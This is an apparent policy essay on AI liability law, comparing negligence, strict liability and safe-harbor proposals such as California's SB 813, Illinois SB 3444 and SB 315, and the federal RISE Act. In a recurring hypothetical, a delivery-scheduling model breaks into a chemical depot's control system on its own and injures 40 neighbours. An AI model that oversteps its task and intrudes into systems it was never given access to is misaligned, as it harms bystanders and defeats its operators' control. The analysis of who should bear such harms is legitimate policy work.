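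Courts have a similar problem with expertise. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), warns that judges without technical knowledge could shape AI development in ways they did not intend. Expert witnesses can help, but van der Merwe and his co-authors note that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the labs. Ramakrishnan suggests letting plaintiffs reach a jury without expert testimony when a model has clearly malfunctioned, such as by encouraging a user to commit suicide. The developer could still show that it had taken reasonable care.

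Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, and a developer may settle a weak claim because winning would cost more. But the expense is usually harder on an injured person than on a large company, and immunity avoids that expense by leaving the victim with nothing. Ramakrishnan favors a less drastic remedy, in which judges dismiss more weak claims early.

Weil and Arnold concede part of this objection. They accept that there may be a case for limiting liability where unfounded claims are likely to be common, as in healthcare, where patients are often injured even when doctors take proper care. They are less worried about unfounded claims over extreme harms, which are rare and easier to identify. They would also give developers, users and intermediaries wide freedom to waive or divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who never had a chance to negotiate. Even without a safe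 harbor, these contracts could prevent much of the litigation over harms to users.

### Insurance and disclosure without liability

Some policymakers hope that insurers will supervise AI developers. Weil and Arnold reply that insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay, so their prices reflect risk only if developers can be held liable. In the power-grid example, a fair premium under strict liability would be $10 million without the trial and $2 million with it. Under a complete defense, it would be close to zero in both cases. Requiring developers to buy insurance would not solve this, because plaintiffs could not win the claims that the policies cover.

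Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators insure themselves up to the cap on their liability, and the public bears most of the risk above it. Weil thinks this makes sense if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes, since operators have no financial reason to reduce the risk above the cap. He criticizes van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung for suggesting the Act as a model. Their article cites the Act only as an example of legislation that changed tort law, and does not discuss the cap.

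A company can't pay more than it owns, which in effect caps its liability. Ramakrishnan argues that this is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. A company that a disaster would bankrupt has little reason under strict liability to make the disaster smaller, but under negligence it can avoid bankruptcy by proving that it was careful. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm. It can choose a basic safety program for $10 million, an advanced one for $50 million or a comprehensive one for $200 million. The following calculation uses his figures.

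| Safety program | Chance of disaster | Total expected cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence, if the advanced program counts as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

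Strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic program, and negligence leads it to choose the advanced one, as Ramakrishnan's argument implies. Neither makes the comprehensive program worth buying, although that program is by far the best for society. If courts demanded it, the developer would do better to buy the basic program and risk bankruptcy. A voluntary safe harbor could get the developer to buy the advanced program, and with more certainty than a negligence trial offers, but not to spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. Getting the developer to buy the comprehensive program would take a legal requirement, or punitive damages for smaller accidents if Weil's scheme worked as intended.

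Liability gives developers a reason not to look for risks, so a legislature could also use a safe harbor to protect developers in return for disclosing what they find. The incentive to avoid creating evidence can even affect how a company releases a model. Ramakrishnan points out that a company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records linking the model to a cyberattack. If the company publishes the model's weights instead, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Strict liability could therefore favor publishing the weights, which is riskier, while a court applying negligence might find that choice itself careless.

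Weil and Arnold think transparency is not worth granting companies protection from liability. They say it would be historically unusual to grant it for measures as light as reporting and outside verification, and they compare AI to climate change, where decades of reasonably clear science did not make fossil fuel companies cut their emissions. There is a precedent, since Congress gave gun makers immunity in 2005 without asking them for safety reports. But a legislature can obtain the same information without giving up liability. Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggest requiring companies to investigate and document risks, and Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against companies that injure someone after failing to do so.

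### Keeping liability alongside new safety laws

Weil does not want to rely on liability alone. He accepts that tort law can't deal with election interference, and that developers may be unable to protect their models from foreign governments' hackers without public help. It would also be hard to hold a company liable under tort law because its published model helped rivals catch up and so pushed another company into releasing a dangerous system. Direct regulation may be needed for all three problems.

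If regulation and liability serve different purposes, a new safety law should contain a savings clause to preserve existing claims. A clause that preserves only negligence claims might prevent courts from later treating frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, whereas one that preserves common-law claims in general would leave that possibility open.

A presumption of reasonable care affects only negligence claims, so a legislature could combine it with strict liability for harm to third parties. But until a state adopts strict liability, most victims will have to rely on negligence, and the presumption will make their cases harder to win.

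Frazier mainly worries that preserving state tort law also preserves the differences between states. He expects small developers to struggle with dozens of sets of rules, and thinks terms such as "unreasonable risk" are too vague while norms for AI are still forming. He wants Congress to prevent this fragmentation. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state. He says strict liability avoids the problem entirely because it gives companies no list of required precautions that could vary by state.

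That is too optimistic, because strict liability in some states and negligence in others would still produce different results for the same accident, and states already disagree about whether software is a product. But a developer can deal with this using a single model, either by making it safe enough for the strictest state or by accepting the expected cost of lawsuits there. Weil also accepts that there is a case for federal liability rules, which would give Frazier uniformity without leaving victims unprotected.

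### Whether liability makes companies more careful

All of these arguments assume that companies respond to the threat of lawsuits. The evidence Ramakrishnan cites is mixed and mostly indirect. Several studies found that damage to their reputation deterred companies more than the money they lost in court. One of them, by Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott, was about criminal fraud, which may be a poor guide to accidents. If publicity is what deters companies, an immunity that ends a case before the plaintiff sees any internal documents removes some of that deterrent as well as the damages. Strict liability would also weaken the deterrent, because plaintiffs would have less need to investigate what the company did wrong.

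Research on car recalls is more relevant to the question. In a 2016 article, Conor Dwyer Reynolds found that private litigators had played a direct investigatory role in starting recalls. This suggests that lawsuits can help regulators find dangers they have missed, even in an industry with extensive safety rules. The finding does not show how much more carefully manufacturers design cars because they expect to be sued.

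Vaccines provide the best evidence for the other side. Nora Freeman Engstrom found that protecting manufacturers from liability had revived the vaccine market, with more research and several new products. Critics of tort law can fairly cite this as a warning about AI. But it also counts against the claim that companies ignore liability, since manufacturers had responded to it strongly, by reconsidering whether to sell vaccines at all. AI developers facing large judgments might likewise withdraw useful products before finding ways to make them safer.

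## Safe-harbor bills of 2025 and 2026 tested against the argument

Legislators in California and Illinois considered excusing AI developers from liability in return for safety certification or published safety reports. California removed the protection before passing its bill. Illinois passed a different bill that requires safety reports and audits.

### Private certifiers and California's SB 813

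In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a government commission that would license several competing private certifiers. A developer that opted in would have to meet its certifier's standards and be audited yearly. In return, it would not be liable in tort when other people misused its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier found that it had broken the rules.

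Victims of misuse, such as a company that a criminal hacks with a certified model's help, would lose the right to sue the developer. They could still sue the criminal, but they would recover money only if they could find the criminal and the criminal could pay. Ball defends this by comparing frontier models to electricity and the telephone network. Someone who loses money to a phone scam can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks no company could afford to pay for everything people do with such a general technology. But a frontier developer can monitor requests and block criminal ones, which phone companies don't do with calls, and Ball's own list of safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests.

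Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the organization that sponsored California's SB 813, but the bill went much further than Ball's plan. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyzed the March 26, 2025 version, which would have had the state attorney general designate the private certifiers. Anyone sued for personal injury or property damage would have had a defense if the AI model or application was certified at the time of the injury. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The defense covered accidents as well as misuse, and its wording was not limited to developers, so a business that used a certified model could apparently have relied on it too.

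The committee called this an immunity in its analysis. It was technically a complete defense, but a defendant had to prove only that the certificate existed, not that anyone had taken care. A plaintiff might therefore never have seen the test records.

According to the analysis, immunity discourages care and leaves injured people to absorb losses that others caused. The analysis also found weaknesses in the certification system: certifiers would audit their own independence, the attorney general could not modify their plans, and Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, usually opponents in liability disputes, both opposed the bill.

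In May 2025, the defense became a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption and would have created a state standards commission. It became law on September 9, 2026, without the commission. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

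The chlorine leak described earlier shows the difference between these versions most clearly. In it, a model scheduling deliveries broke into a chemical depot's control system, and 40 neighbors were hurt.

| Proposal | Effect of certification or an audit on the neighbors' claim |
|---|---|
| Ball's plan | None, because nobody misused the model |
| SB 813, March 2025 | The claim fails |
| SB 813, May 2025 | The neighbors must overcome a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
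| SB 813 as enacted | The jury weighs the audit with the other evidence |

The enacted clause largely repeats the rule most courts already follow. It also refers to a completed audit, whether or not the developer passed it, so a critical audit might help the plaintiff.

Under the new law, California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for approving auditors, which the law calls independent verification organizations. The auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire one, and it is too early to say whether they will pay for audits that don't protect them from lawsuits.

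### Who the certifiers would work for

Weil objected to SB 813 mainly because it bound people who had no say in the arrangement, such as a pedestrian hit by a certified self-driving car. He told The Cognitive Revolution in mid-2025 that he could accept a shield against claims by users, who can choose a product whose certifier has a good reputation, knowing that this means giving up the right to sue.

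Certifiers would also have little commercial reason to protect that pedestrian. Developers want the most lenient certifier their customers will tolerate, and customers mostly care about their own safety. Sometimes their safety conflicts with that of outsiders, as when protecting a car's passengers from a small risk puts people outside at a larger one. Even without a conflict, the harm to outsiders may be far greater, as with pollution, so a certifier that protected users well could still leave most of the danger in place.

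A strict government could prevent this by refusing to license lenient certifiers, but Weil doubts that it could often identify them. If safety is easy to measure, the state can set a standard itself, just as it limits a power plant's emissions per kilowatt-hour. If nobody can measure safety, officials can't judge a certifier's standards either. Private certification makes sense only if the government can't assess the models itself but can assess the certifiers. Weil thinks this is possible but sees no strong evidence for it, and he judges the bill as introduced to be worse than no bill.

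Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins law professor and economist who developed the idea of regulatory markets, and Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman answered similar concerns in The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*. Hadfield agreed that the system would be only as good as the government's oversight of the certifiers. Officials would set the result they wanted, such as state-of-the-art safeguards against AI helping amateurs build bioweapons, and revoke the license of any certifier that failed to deliver it. Certifiers would compete to show they could do better, and would have a reason to expose rivals that misled the government.

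The host, Nathan Labenz, brought up the credit-rating agencies, whose poor ratings contributed to the financial crisis. Hadfield replied that the government had required companies to use those agencies, protected the agencies from liability, and barely supervised their work. Freedman added that regulators should examine each certifier's finances, because a certifier that would go bankrupt if it rejected four of the five leading labs would find a way to approve them.

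These safeguards protect the certifier's independence better than they protect victims. Ball's main safeguard against leniency is that if a certifier loses its license, every developer it certified loses its liability protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid careless certifiers. But under SB 813 as introduced, the defense depended on whether the model was certified when the injury happened, so revoking the license afterward would not have helped the people whose injuries prompted the revocation. A government might also hesitate to revoke the license of a certifier that covered most of the industry.

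Hadfield and Freedman defended the presumption, not the original defense. Hadfield said people could still sue, and that the aim was to decide what care requires before anyone is hurt instead of after years of litigation. Freedman called the presumption a light touch and wanted to exclude the largest harms from the bill. That exclusion would have answered part of Weil's objection, but people injured in smaller accidents would still have faced the presumption without having chosen the certifier.

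Hadfield originally proposed that the government require companies to buy the services of an approved private regulator, with no liability shield. The shield came later, as a way to attract customers while there were too few certifiers to make the purchase compulsory.

Weil floated a compromise in which the shield would apply only to claims by users, and developers without certification would be strictly liable. He said the people behind SB 813 had shown some openness to the second part. The offer might still attract developers, since many of the lawsuits they worry about come from users. But by Weil's own argument, if certified developers were liable to third parties only for negligence, an injured bystander would still lose in court whenever nobody knew how to prevent the accident.

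### The Illinois shield for the largest harms

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability only for extreme harms, which it called "critical harms." It defined a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or result from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

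News reports described the shield more broadly. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, wrote that developers would not be liable for causing deaths or damage on this scale. But a developer would probably not have been protected if a criminal had used its model to plan and carry out a $2 billion cyberattack, because a person would have directed the attack. It would have been protected if the model had carried out the same attack on its own. Ball's plan would roughly reverse these two outcomes.

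To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report of its test results at release. The protocol needed only high-level summaries of topics such as testing, safeguards and cybersecurity. The developer chose its own danger thresholds and had to give only examples of what it might do if a model reached them. It could also redact trade secrets. Because the requirement to follow the protocol applied only before release, a developer that promised to monitor its model and then stopped could apparently have kept its protection.

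A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. A developer could skip the new protocol and report if it had evaluated an earlier model in a similar way and did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risk. None of these routes required an independent body to find that the model was safe.

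The threshold would have created a strange incentive, because a negligent developer could owe less for injuring more people. In the chlorine leak, the neighbors' losses averaged $500,000 each. At that rate, a negligent developer would owe $49.5 million if its model seriously injured 99 people, but nothing if it injured 100. Ball suggested a possible variation on the certification plan that would do the opposite, giving full protection for smaller harms, perhaps up to $500 million in property damage, and weaker or no protection above that.

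The Illinois threshold's liability shield makes a difference for a $2 billion disaster, which is well within the $10 billion or so that Weil thought insurance could cover. A defender of the threshold could argue that the shield matters little because no developer can pay for a true catastrophe, and that may hold for a disaster costing $1 trillion.

SB 3444 would not have barred claims over warning shots below the threshold. It might still have blocked the punitive damages Weil proposes in those cases, since a developer could argue that punitive damages for the risk of a critical harm amounted to holding it liable for one.

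Developers would have lost the shield only if they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that this set the bar very low, because fault usually doesn't matter when a company engages in highly dangerous activities. Courts have not decided that frontier AI is such an activity, but the bill would have protected a careless developer even from an ordinary negligence claim. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible," since developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

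OpenAI supported the bill. In a statement to Wired that Quartz (2026) reproduced, its spokesperson Jamie Radice praised such approaches for reducing the risk of serious harm while allowing people and businesses in Illinois to use the technology. That argument supports the bill's safety requirements more than its immunity. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." It backed SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child-protection plans and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children.

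SB 3444 did not reach a vote of the full Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records four deadline extensions before the bill went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. Within days, legislators passed SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. The act covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage.

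The Illinois law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework and to hire outside auditors every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). It makes mandatory much of what SB 3444 offered to reward with immunity, and it adds audits. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the new bill, which suggests that legislatures don't need to offer immunity to get safety reports, at least from companies this large.

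Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and its audits begin in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Victims therefore can't sue for a breach of the law itself, but that restriction alone doesn't stop them from bringing an ordinary negligence claim.

### Bills that would extend liability

Weil has also helped write legislation that would make developers liable more often. He worked with Alex Bores in New York and Victoria Gu in Rhode Island on two similar bills, which he described to The Cognitive Revolution. The bills apply when an AI system does something that would make a person liable in tort. The model's developer would be liable, even if it took reasonable care, when neither the user nor any company between them intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

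The closest comparison in existing law is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work. Courts can't easily apply that rule to AI because an AI system is not a legal person and can't commit a tort. The bills would avoid this problem by applying the law as if a person had done the same thing. In the chlorine leak, the neighbors could recover from the developer even if no known technique would have stopped the model, provided that the freight company had no reason to expect a break-in.

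Developers might respond by warning customers about every failure they can think of, and then argue that the customer should have anticipated the accident. A court that accepted this too readily would leave victims with a claim against a small business that couldn't pay. The outcome would depend largely on how specific a warning had to be.

The bills create no new liability when someone deliberately misuses a model or modifies it for a harmful purpose, although existing negligence and product liability law would still apply. Weil thinks developers should be liable for some misuse, though, and doubts that negligence is always strong enough. The exclusion was a political choice. In the debate over SB 1047, opponents could ask why a developer should pay for a criminal's acts when a knife manufacturer doesn't. It is harder to object to making developers pay for harm the user never intended.

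The bills are more compatible with Ball's plan than the dispute over safe harbors suggests. Ball would protect certified developers when people misuse their models, while the bills impose strict liability when a model misbehaves on its own, so a state could do both. Ball and Weil would then disagree only about victims of misuse, who would lose their negligence claims under Ball's plan but keep them under Weil's.

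The bills also give developers a defense when an AI system takes over a human task such as driving or medical care. The developer can avoid liability by showing that the system met the standard of care expected of a human. Weil said this defense would also apply to existing law.

This is a better test than a published protocol because it depends on how the system behaved when it injured someone. Still, a developer could escape liability despite leaving out a cheap improvement. If a self-driving car brakes as quickly as a careful driver but a $50 software change would have let it stop in half the distance, a plaintiff might win under current product liability law by pointing to the safer design. The plaintiff might lose under the defense Weil described. Even a bill meant to extend liability could therefore reduce it in some cases.

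Labenz also worried that more liability might lead developers to keep their best models for internal use, and the public would then lose the chance to discover problems gradually. Weil replied that his approach also covers harm from internal use, but conceded that liability would do less good if keeping models in-house prevented only the small accidents.

In mid-2025, Weil expected neither bill to advance that year but said both legislators wanted to keep trying. The technology industry's opposition had been milder than they expected and consisted mostly of general complaints that liability would slow innovation.

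### Federal immunity and federal audits

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a narrower federal liability shield in June 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would protect developers from civil liability for errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use their products to serve clients. The developer would have to publish documents describing the model's training data, testing, limitations and instructions, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure. A developer that missed that deadline would lose immunity for later harm that resulted from the omission. The act would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

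Under the RISE Act, a patient injured because a doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnosis could still sue the doctor for malpractice, so there would usually be someone to pay. But the patient did not choose the software, and the malpractice claim could fail if the doctor used it with reasonable care. The immunity also covers claims by people who aren't clients. If a licensed engineer relied on an AI calculation and a balcony collapsed onto the street, an injured passerby might be unable to sue the developer. The bill expressly preempts state claims that fall within the immunity, but not claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation or uses outside professional work.

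Broader preemption has been harder to pass. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Weil was pleased but thought Congress might return to a narrower version.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the draft would require large frontier developers to let federally licensed auditors check their compliance twice a year. This is close to Hadfield's original idea, because the audits would be compulsory and auditors would not need a liability shield to attract customers.

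A federal audit system's effect on injured people would depend on its preemption and savings clauses. If Congress did not preserve state tort claims, a developer that passed its audits could argue that a jury had no right to demand more. Under a clause like the one in California's SB 813, the jury would weigh the audit as evidence.
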